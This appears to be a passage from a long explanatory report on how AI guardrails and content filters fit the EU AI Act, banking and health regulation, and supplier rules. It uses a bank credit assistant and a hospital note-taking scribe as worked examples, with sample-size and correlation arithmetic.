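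| 13, instructions for use | Known limits of each check | Guidance on interpreting a credit assessment | Instructions that give accuracy, limits and oversight measures |
| 14, human oversight | Sends some cases to a person and can stop an action | Staff with the time, skill and authority to overrule the system | Records of reviews and of overruled decisions |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Stops some attacks and faulty replies | Accurate credit assessments | Error rates on loans, attacks on the whole system |
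| 17, quality management | A safeguard that procedures can refer to | The procedures, and people responsible for them | Written procedures and proof that staff follow them |
| 26, deployers' duties | Alerts and part of the logs | Trained supervisors, relevant input data, notices to applicants | Training records, copies of notices, logs kept for at least six months |
| 72, monitoring after launch | Running counts of flags and blocks | Data on repayments, complaints and wrongful rejections | A monitoring plan and regular analysis of outcomes |

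Article 9 requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, and then add measures to control the risks that remain. Most guardrails belong in the second step. If the credit assistant doesn't need to see other customers' accounts, the bank should cut off its access to them before buying a filter for leaks. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so a bank that wrote down its acceptable error rates before testing its guardrails has already begun to meet this requirement.

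A guardrail helps least with Article 10, since unfair lending shows up only across many applicants. To compare the approval rates of two groups, the bank needs roughly this many applicants in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. With 1.96 and 0.84, the bank has a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the bank approves 70% of men and 67% of women, it needs about 3,800 applicants of each sex to detect the gap reliably. It then has to work out whether incomes, debts or unfair treatment explain the gap.

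The guardrail can add its own bias. Suppose the input check wrongly blocks 1% of messages from native German speakers and 4% of messages from everyone else. If 10,000 people from each group apply with one message each, the check interrupts 100 applications in the first group and 400 in the second. The credit model never receives those messages, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

Testing for ethnic bias requires sensitive data, whose use European law generally restricts. A new Article 4a lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, but a provider of a high-risk system must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Sex isn't among the specially protected categories, so the bank doesn't need this permission to compare women with men, but ordinary data protection law still applies.

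Human oversight under Article 14 has to cover more than the flagged messages. Reviewers must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output, and must know that people tend to trust machines too much. If eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, staff may start to release messages without reading them. A polite but unjustified loan refusal breaks no content policy, so the guardrail would never flag it for review. The bank should therefore also give reviewers a random sample of credit decisions.

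Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't give a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider has to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. For the credit assistant, this means the accuracy of its loan decisions. A guardrail that stops 90% of prompt injections makes the system harder to attack, but if the credit model rejects 8% of people who would have repaid, the guardrail doesn't change that rate.

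Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article's rules on both subjects, so the bank will have to choose its own limits and be ready to defend them. (A system that meets the cybersecurity rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, counts as meeting those in Article 15.)

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. A respected official benchmark could eventually let buyers compare guard models on the same terms, which they can't do now.

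Quality management under Article 17 includes plans for securing the supply of whatever the system depends on. LLM Guard's owner has abandoned it, so a bank that built the library into its credit assistant would need a plan for the loss of support. Banks can meet much of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

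Even with better logs, monitoring after launch can't show the bank whether the people it rejected would have repaid their loans, because the bank only sees repayments from people it approved. To estimate wrongful rejections, it could have experienced staff reassess a random sample of refusals, or approve a small number of borderline applicants and track whether they repay. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers of credit systems three months to use it before the rules start.

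### Guardrails that are high-risk themselves

The guardrail itself could be classed as high-risk. Suppose the bank adds a telephone version of the assistant that checks customers' voices for fear, because scammers often pressure their victims into moving money quickly. Inferring emotions from a voice is emotion recognition, which is on the high-risk list. Under Article 50, the bank would normally also have to tell callers about it. Checking typed messages for signs of pressure wouldn't count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition requires biometric data, such as data from a face or voice.

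A guardrail in a regulated product may count as a "safety component", which the July amendment defines to include a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. A guard model that stops a medical device's assistant from recommending a dangerous dose could well fit this definition. If the device also needs an outside safety assessment, the guard model's maker or the device manufacturer may have to treat the model as a high-risk system from August 2028.

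### What the makers of free components owe

The bank needs information from its suppliers to complete its technical documentation. Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

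The duty doesn't apply to people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Without this exemption, a volunteer who published a small library could have to supply paperwork to every bank that downloaded it, and many volunteers would stop publishing. The original Act only encourages these developers to provide documentation such as model cards. A separate provision exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans or Article 50.

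The exemption is less clear for the best-known tools than for a volunteer's library.

| Component | Does its maker owe the bank an agreement? |
|---|---|
| Outside copy of LLM Guard | Probably not, if the maintainers don't make money from it |
| NeMo Guardrails, free version | Unclear, because NVIDIA also sells support for it |
| NeMo Guardrails, paid version | Probably |
| Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard | Probably not, if they are too specialised to count as general-purpose models |
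| Llama Guard 3 | Probably, because Meta's licence restricts some users |

The doubt about NVIDIA comes from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under these, the open-source exceptions don't cover components that a company makes money from, including through paid technical support. Even if Meta owes the bank an agreement, a bank that only downloaded the model may find it hard to get Meta to sign one.

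Where the exemption applies, the bank still has to document the component, test it and explain its weaknesses to a supervisor, with only the public documentation to help. A free library can therefore cost more to use in a credit assistant than in a question-answering one. The bank can read the source code, which a seller of closed software might not allow, but it has to pay someone who can understand it.

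### Bans that depend on safeguards

Under one part of the Act, a product's legality can depend directly on its guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. The second ban targets "nudifier" apps and covers images, video, audio and similar material.

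A provider breaks the bans by marketing a system that is meant to produce such material. It also breaks them with a general image tool if the tool produces the material as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse. A company that merely uses someone else's system (a deployer) breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material, whatever safeguards the system has.

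Neither version of the bank's assistant generates images, so these bans don't affect it. But many banks let customers design their own payment cards. If the bank built an AI tool to edit customers' photographs for these cards, some people would upload pictures of a colleague or a former partner and ask it to remove their clothes.

The amendment's twelfth recital lists safeguards that could count, including "runtime prompt guardrails", content filters, refusal training, restrictions on use, abuse detection and ways for people to report content. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Installing a well-known filter might help meet the first condition, but the second requires a test on the bank's own tool.

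A filter with a good detection rate may still be too weak on its own. If it catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of success, which looks a lot like a reproducible outcome. Suspending the account after three flagged attempts lowers that chance to 27%, and suspending it after one lowers it to 10%. Abuse detection therefore matters about as much as the filter. The bank can also set a very strict threshold, because hardly any customers need nudity on a bank card, and if the filter rejects a customer's beach photograph, the customer can choose another.

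Mistakes here are expensive. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Why a popular library gives no presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity is a real legal advantage for a company that follows a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof, so that public authorities have to show that the company does not comply. A standard earns this status in four steps:

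1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on particular legal requirements.
2. The standards bodies, for AI mainly CEN and CENELEC, draft it by consensus among experts and put it to national standards organisations.
3. The Commission checks whether the result reflects the law.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

More downloads would not complete any of these steps for NeMo Guardrails. The library is also a product, whereas a standard sets out requirements that many products can meet.

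The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, completed the process this autumn. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Commission had requested a new standard because the aims and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 differ from the Act's.

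| Standard | Subject | Main articles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | 12 to 15 | Draft, in two parts |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard, which gives no presumption of conformity. The three drafts matter most for guardrails because they cover how the system behaves in use. A bank that follows EN 18286 today gets the presumption only for its quality management. That presumption may be more useful to the bank's vendors, which can't rely on financial governance rules instead.

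The bank can also comply without harmonised standards. Its technical documentation must either list the standards the bank applied or describe in detail how else the bank met the requirements. That description should include the guardrail library and the test results that show it works.

A more serious argument for giving popular tools some legal weight rests on Article 8, which is probably the closest the Act comes to recognising a de facto standard. Article 8 requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the high-risk requirements. If most banks ran the same guard model, a bank could argue that using it reflected the state of the art, and a supervisor might ask a bank without a guard model to explain why it had none.

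Wide use is weak evidence that a guardrail meets the state of the art, which depends on what good current technology can do. Llama Guard 3 is still in use through Cloudflare, despite its poor results in Bloomberg's finance test. A supervisor who knew of better models might cite its popularity as a sign that the industry had fallen behind. Nobody has yet tested this argument, because the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027.

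### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the formal process for writing AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts involved, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

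The complaint relied partly on a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in *James Elliott Construction*, which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argued that the public should therefore know who writes them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and check the final text. Seven of its officials were observers on the committee for AI standards, and in early 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But it maintained that the technical content is the job of the standards bodies, which are private. It had already told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from.

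The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nonetheless asked the Commission for improvements.

NeMo Guardrails is in some ways more open than a harmonised standard, because anyone can read its code, see each change and find out which account made it. But NVIDIA can change a default or drop a feature without asking anyone, while a harmonised standard has to satisfy national standards organisations and then the Commission. The European Parliament or a member state can also formally object to the standard afterwards. A company that distrusts the standards committee because of its ties to large technology companies therefore gains little by relying on a library that one of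 those companies controls.

### Testing claims of compliance

Vendors often promise that a guardrail helps with the AI Act, which can be true even when the guardrail covers very little of the Act. F5, which owns CalypsoAI, sells a package of guardrail rules for the Act that covers only prohibited uses. None of the ten articles in the credit assistant's table concerns those uses, so a bank that installed the package would still have to deal with all ten.

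Even for prohibited uses, a filter can check only what passes through it. The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, such as treating people badly because of behaviour unrelated to the decision. A filter might stop an employee who types, "Rank these customers by how respectable their friends are." It would not detect that the bank's credit model already used data from customers' social media accounts, because that happens inside the model, so someone has to examine the model's inputs. The bank should also ask whether any guardrail package covers the two bans that started in December.

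A different weakness of checklists is that they show only that evidence exists. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no questions for companies. One is whether the company has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. This is a sensible first check, and many companies would fail it. But a bank could document that its guardrail misses 78% of problem messages and still answer yes, so a person has to decide whether the result is good enough.

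In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Philipp Guldimann and colleagues translated the EU AI Act's broad principles into technical requirements that benchmarks could measure. They tested 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They also found that the benchmarks were inadequate for some of the requirements. Those models are now old, but the method is still limited because a benchmark of a language model doesn't cover the documents, guardrails, credit data and staff that a bank would use with it. The Act applies to the whole system.

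A bank can also write some of its rules as code, so that its build server refuses to release a new version that breaks them. For the credit assistant, the server might check that:

- the ownership check runs before every tool call that touches an account
- each threshold matches the value that the responsible manager approved
- the latest test report is newer than the latest change to any model, prompt or guardrail
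- the false-positive rate for each language is below the agreed limit

These checks would stop a developer from quietly raising a threshold, and the server's records would be useful evidence for Articles 9 and 17. The checks are also easy to repeat, which suits requirements that apply for the life of the system. The quality of the result depends on what the bank chose to check. If a manager had approved a limit of 5% for every language, the server would pass the guardrail that blocks 1% of native German speakers and 4% of everyone else.

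## What financial and health regulators expect

A financial supervisor can ask about the bank's guardrails without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk rules, because older rules on models, technology suppliers and the treatment of customers already cover the simpler assistant, which only explains fees and freezes cards. If the Frankfurt bank also runs it through subsidiaries in New York, London and Singapore, one set of guardrails has to satisfy supervisors in four jurisdictions.

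### American guidance on models

Under SR 11-7, the main American guidance from 2011 until April 2026, regulators asked banks to validate their models independently and review each one at least once a year. The federal bank regulators then replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still describes validation before first use, monitoring, an inventory of models, clear roles, documentation and checks on vendors' products. But it sets no fixed interval for reviews and doesn't mention guardrails or content filters. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from badly managed models. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

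Whether the guidance covers a guard model depends on how the model works. The guidance excludes fixed rules, such as a pattern that finds card numbers. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. It therefore probably covers LLM Guard's toxicity classifier, which only produces a score, and probably doesn't cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its reasoning. Llama Guard is hard to place because it is a generative model used as a classifier. The guidance may thus cover a small classifier that screens a message but not the large model that answers it.

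These distinctions should matter little to a bank, since the same footnote leaves the bank's own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance excludes. More guidance may follow. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it would issue a request for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

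If the New York subsidiary also sells investments, it answers to FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded brokers that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The notice creates no new duties, but the existing rules are binding, including the requirement that brokers supervise their business. FINRA added that a broker using generative AI for that supervision, for instance to review staff emails, should have policies on model risk, data privacy and accuracy. A guard model that screens brokers' messages to customers would be one such use.

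FINRA's 2026 oversight report is more specific. It suggests logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was used, and having people review outputs. It also mentions guardrails as a way to restrict what AI agents do, which for the bank means limits on tool calls more than a filter for offensive text.

### Britain and Singapore

The London subsidiary has two regulators. One is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness. Its statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement sets out expectations instead of rules, but a PRA supervisor can press a bank to meet them. They include independent validation, a ranking of models by importance, and a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. SS1/23 counts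 methods with qualitative output as models, so a guard model that outputs "unsafe" fits its definition much more easily than the American one, which covers only "quantitative estimates". SS1/23 doesn't mention AI guardrails either.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, has long said that it won't write rules specifically for AI. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice instead. According to a Latham & Watkins article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover customers' outcomes, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready.

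The examples aren't binding, but the Consumer Duty behind the first area is. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, to check whether customers get them, and to avoid putting unreasonable barriers in their way. A filter that keeps blocking people who write "fraud" or "stolen" could be such a barrier. The bank would then be breaching the FCA's rules because its guardrail was too strict, even if it had never let a harmful message through.

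Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: oversight with clear accountability, control of risks across a system's life, control of risks from third-party AI, and effort in proportion to the risk. Filters aren't among them. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

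The bank has until October 2027 to meet MAS's expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet those on life cycle controls and staff capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents, as Tan reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

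The most detailed text on filters is an industry document, the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). It draws on the experience of ten banks, and in the foreword a MAS official encourages the whole industry to use it. The association released it publicly in March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The handbook defines guardrails much more broadly than software makers do, as "guidelines and processes" that prevent or reduce risks, which can include staff training.

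Six of its controls concern filtering. One screens customers' prompts and can reject them, replace words or have another model rephrase them. Another screens replies before the customer sees them, and can reject the prompt, regenerate the reply or add a caveat. A third checks how closely a reply matches its source documents, which might catch a wrong deadline for a card dispute. The banks rated filtering less complex to set up than testing or human review, which may help explain why companies so often start with it.

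The handbook varies the level of human review by task. Directing a customer to a form may need only occasional checks, while approving a reimbursement may need much closer ones. The handbook also calls one set of free test datasets "industry-standard". These come from Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit for evaluating language models, and are not guardrails.

### DORA and technology suppliers

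In Frankfurt, the bank must comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a directly binding law that has applied since January 2025. DORA covers a bank's ability to keep its technology running and secure, but does not name any AI guardrails.

If the bank rents Amazon's filter, the filter counts under DORA as a technology service from an outside supplier. The bank must check the supplier beforehand, enter the contract in a register, and make sure the contract covers terms such as service levels, help with incidents and the right to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs an exit plan and the right to inspect and audit the supplier. Card freezing may well be such a function, particularly if most customers freeze their cards through the assistant.

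A copy of NeMo Guardrails that the bank downloaded for free and runs itself probably isn't a service under DORA, because no one is providing it as a service. If so, DORA's contract rules don't apply, but the bank still has duties of its own. DORA's technical standards require banks to track the open-source libraries behind important functions, scan those systems for vulnerabilities at least once a week, and, where feasible, test open-source code before using it. If the bank had kept LLM Guard, the weekly scan could keep finding the same unfixed flaw indefinitely.

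| Document | Binding? | What it asks for that affects a guardrail | AI guardrails or filters named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (SR 26-2) | No | Validation, monitoring, inventory, vendor checks | No |
| FINRA's notice and 2026 report | No, but the underlying rules are | Supervision, logs, human review | Yes, for agents |
| PRA's SS1/23 | Expectations, not rules | Independent validation, a named senior manager | No |
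| FCA's October 2026 examples | No, but the Consumer Duty is | Good outcomes for customers, accountability | Not among the three main areas |
| MAS guidelines | No, but they affect MAS's assessments | Oversight, life cycle controls, third-party checks | Not among the four main expectations |
| Singapore banks' handbook | No | Filtering, testing, human review | Yes, in detail |
| DORA | Yes | Supplier contracts, tracking and testing of software | No |

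### Validating the guard model

The bank can meet most of these expectations at once by treating its guard model as a separate model from the one that writes the replies. For example, if it has downloaded IBM's Granite Guardian to flag replies that give investment advice, it would start by listing Granite Guardian in its model inventory.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, with a checksum that identifies the exact file |
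| Source | Public download, Apache 2.0 licence, no support contract |
| Purpose | Flag draft replies that give investment advice |
| Not approved for | Credit decisions, or languages other than English and German |
| Owner | Head of digital customer service |
| Settings | Policy text version 3, threshold 0.6 |
| If it fails | Fixed replies and transfer to staff |
| Next review | March 2027, or any change of model, policy or threshold |

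A guardrail's owner should be someone who has to deal with the problems when it works badly, such as the head of customer service, who hears from customers whose questions it blocks. The developer who installed it may have moved to another team.

Next the bank ranks the model by how much depends on it. Under the American guidance, this means considering the model's purpose and how heavily the business relies on its output. Granite Guardian would rank fairly low if it only labelled conversations for a monthly report, but much higher if it could block a customer's message about a stolen card.

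A validator then checks whether the model suits the job. For a credit model, the validator might go through the equations. That is hardly possible for a neural network with 8 billion parameters, but the Federal Reserve accepts that comparison with other models may be more practical. The validator can read the model card, compare IBM's definition of harm with the bank's policy, and run two rival guard models on the same replies. If all three models miss "Should I buy SPY today?", switching to either rival won't fix the problem.

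The measurement can use the bank's own labelled test, with its limits set in advance. Validation adds independence. The Federal Reserve wants "effective challenge" from people who have the expertise to criticise the model, enough distance from its developers to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. At a small bank, this might be one person from the fraud department and one from outside. If they find that the guard model misses a third of the advice given in German, they need to be able to stop the launch in Germany.

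If a new attack is spreading, a bank may want to turn on a new guard model before anyone has finished testing it. The American guidance allows this, provided the bank tells the people who rely on the model about its limits and adds controls. For example, the bank might let the model flag messages but not block them for the first month.

After launch, the bank can watch for sudden changes. If the model normally flags 0.3% of replies and the assistant sends 20,000 a week, the bank should expect about 60 flags. By chance alone, the number would nearly always fall between 37 and 83, which is within three standard deviations of 60. A week with 120 flags means that something has changed, such as the customers' questions, the main model or the settings.

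Counting flags can't show what the model misses, and a random sample of unflagged replies will turn up few misses because they are rare. The bank therefore has to keep running its collection of known bad replies through the model and add new ones to the collection from complaints. The Singapore banks also want a plan for bad results, which might mean going back to an older version, switching to a backup model or handing the work to staff.

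SR 11-7's yearly review no longer applies in the United States, but reviewing a guard model every year is still a sensible default, because attackers and customers change their wording even when the model stays the same.

### Working without a supplier

Validating a bought model normally involves asking the seller questions. The American guidance says that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but that banks should still try to understand how a vendor's model was designed and how it performs. A bank that downloads a free model may have all the code and every parameter, but nobody has to tell the validator whether the training data included German bank customers, warn the bank about a flaw, fix it by a certain date or cooperate with the bank's supervisor.

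Under the MAS guidelines, financial institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties developed, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). That seems broad enough to include a free guard model. During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for Asian financial markets, asked MAS to focus its third-party expectations on AI that a firm procures directly from a supplier. A model downloaded without a contract does not fit that category well. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* reports that the draft asked for controls on third-party AI that were adequate for the risk, a test a bank could apply whether or not it had paid for the AI.

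A downloaded model is in one respect easier to validate than a cloud service, because the file on the bank's server stays the same until the bank replaces it. Last month's test results therefore still describe the model running today, whereas a cloud provider may update its filter without the bank noticing. The bank can also run a million test messages through its own copy without asking permission or paying per message.

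The bank can appoint an engineer to take on the work a supplier would otherwise do, which includes following security notices, keeping a copy of the code and the model, and testing a replacement before the bank needs one. Alternatively, it can pay NVIDIA or a consultancy for support, which gives it someone to contact but also a contract it must manage under DORA.

### Patient data in prompts

A hospital's doctors might use an AI note-taker, often called an ambient scribe, that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's file.

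In the United States, the hospital must follow HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information, which doesn't mention AI guardrails. If the hospital sends patient data to an outside company that handles it on the hospital's behalf, it needs a contract called a business associate agreement. A cloud guardrail receives every message it checks, so using one can mean signing an agreement with another company. A guard model on the hospital's own servers doesn't send patient data to its maker, so the hospital has the advantage of not needing an agreement with the maker, though the lack of a contract is a problem for a bank's validator.

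The hospital should sign the agreement even if it masks names and numbers first. HIPAA exempts data that no longer identifies anyone, but under the simpler of its two methods, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier, including most dates, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Suppose a masking tool catches 98% of identifiers and a typical note contains ten. If the misses are independent, about 18% of notes will leave the hospital with at least one identifier still in them. Such a tool is also unlikely to recognise that a phrase like "the mayor's youngest son" can identify a patient. Masking is still worth doing because it reduces what a leak would expose.

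HIPAA requires systems that hold electronic patient data to record activity, and a guardrail's log can help meet that requirement. But if the log copies blocked prompts that contain patient data, the hospital has to protect the log too, and few people there may know about it.

### Medical devices and note-taking tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It has generally not regulated AI scribes that only draft notes, but it would probably regulate a chatbot that tells patients what dose to take.

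The FDA has addressed generative AI mostly in nonbinding papers. In a November 2024 discussion paper for an advisory committee, it raised the problem of devices built on a language model that a third party controls and can change. In a January 2025 draft on AI devices in general, it asked makers to report how well a device performs for different groups of patients, how well people perform when they use it, and how the maker will monitor it after launch.

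The binding rules for medical devices are older and broader. A maker must satisfy the FDA that most higher-risk devices are safe and effective before selling them. Afterwards it must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. For devices that connect to the internet, it must also give the FDA a list of the software components inside, including open-source ones. The list would include NeMo Guardrails if the device used it, but this doesn't mean the FDA has approved the library. According to the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, a maker that uses such software gives up control over how it develops but remains responsible for the device.

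Even changing a guardrail's threshold may require a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device maker can avoid this by having the FDA authorise a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests each change must pass. Such a plan makes sense for a maker that expects to replace its guard model every year.

England is stricter about scribes. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, published guidance on them in April 2025. It considers a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations likely to be a medical device, which must be registered in at least the lowest risk class. It also expects clinicians to check each note before it enters the record. The guidance isn't law, but it relies on two mandatory clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the company that makes a product and DCB0160 for the hospital that uses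 it. Each requires a hazard log, a written case that the product is safe enough, and a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician, so an engineer with expertise in guard models can't sign off the product's safety alone.

### Evidence of harm to patients

The clinical safety officer starts with ways a patient could be hurt. For example, a patient says, "I'm allergic to penicillin", and the draft note leaves it out. The officer estimates how much harm that could cause and how often it is likely to happen, then lists what would prevent the harm, such as a doctor reading the draft or an older allergy record that contradicts the note.

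A content filter can't help with any of this, because a note that omits the allergy contains nothing offensive or illegal, and no private information that shouldn't be there. It would pass every Llama Guard category. Comparing the draft with the transcript might catch the omission, unless the speech software misheard the patient.

Suppose the hospital has 100,000 consultations a year and 2% of the drafts contain a factual error. If a tenth of those errors could cause serious harm and doctors correct 90% of them, about 20 dangerous errors a year will reach patients' files. None would appear in the filter's log, so clinicians have to compare notes with recordings to find them, and the hospital has to look at what happened to patients afterwards.

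Estimating the rate of dangerous errors requires checking a lot of notes. If clinicians checked 3,000 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 100 a year at this hospital. Doctors may also catch fewer mistakes after months of good drafts than they did in the first week, so a trial at launch could overstate how well their checks work.

A filter can add hazards of its own. Patients talk to doctors about suicide, sexual abuse and drug use, and guard models have categories for all three. If an output check removed a mention of suicidal thoughts from a note, the next doctor might not know to ask about them. The guardrail therefore belongs in the hazard log both as a protection against some risks and as a cause of others.

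### What each regulator would accept

If a guardrail blocks a draft reply containing another person's account number or diagnosis, the log entry is useful evidence under DORA or HIPAA. Their security rules require safeguards of this kind, and the entry shows that one existed and worked on that occasion. An examiner following FINRA's suggestions would also ask who reviews the logs, and a validator applying the PRA's expectations would want to know how many similar replies got through.

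The FCA would be more interested in the customer who asked for help and was refused. If that customer then spent an hour on the phone while a thief used the card, the guardrail contributed to a harm as well as preventing one. A clinical safety officer would ask whether the blocked text left a gap in the patient's record.

Banks and hospitals can use a guardrail's records as part of the proof that they comply with rules on security and record keeping. But rules on customer outcomes and clinical safety concern what happened to people, which a guardrail doesn't observe. A bank can connect its guardrail records to customer outcomes by giving each blocked message a reference number and attaching that number to any complaint, phone call or fraud report that follows. It could then tell the FCA how many of the customers whose messages it blocked last month still managed to freeze their cards, and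 how long it took them.

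## What happens when many companies rely on the same guardrails

When many organisations depend on the same component, they can fail together. This situation is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety. For example, a customer may have accounts at two banks whose assistants run the same guard model at the same threshold. If one assistant blocks the customer's message about a stolen card, the other will probably block it too.

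Companies that rely on the same guardrails can share three kinds of problems. If they use the same guard model, they may all miss the same harmful messages. A package they all install may have a security flaw, or an attacker may publish a malicious version of it, which puts their systems at risk however good the filtering is. And their tools may use the same hazard taxonomy, which applies its makers' values to every company's customers. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a bank that adds a second guard model to catch what the first one misses also gives attackers a second package to target.

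A shared guardrail can cause trouble even if not every company uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. Cloudflare's customers can share Llama Guard without knowing it.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose 100 banks each run a guardrail that misses 5% of harmful messages, and the same harmful message reaches all of them. On average, five banks miss it, whether their errors are unrelated or identical. The difference lies in the spread around that average. If n is the number of banks, p the miss rate and ρ the correlation between any two banks' misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then:

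variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between banks | Average number that miss a message | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 51.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 239.9 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 475 | 21.8 |

Suppose 100 banks each use a guardrail that misses 5% of the messages it should block. If the guardrails' errors are unrelated, more than ten banks will miss the same message only about 1% of the time. If the errors are identical, all 100 banks will miss it 5% of the time, and none will miss it the other 95% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors makes the variance in the number of banks that miss a message nearly eleven times as large as it would be with unrelated errors.

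Variety in guardrails can help a fraudster who is able to try every bank, because the fraudster needs to get past only one. If each guardrail misses 5% of harmful messages and the errors are unrelated, 99.4% of those messages will get past at least one of the 100 banks. If the guardrails are identical, only 5% will get through, but each of those will work at all 100 banks. Variety also helps honest customers, who need only one bank that works. If three banks each wrongly block 1% of messages, a customer with accounts at all three has a one-in-a-million chance of being blocked at every one when the errors are unrelated, and a one-in-a-hundred chance when they are identical.

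Correlation also matters inside a single bank that runs two filters in series. If each misses a share p of harmful messages, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

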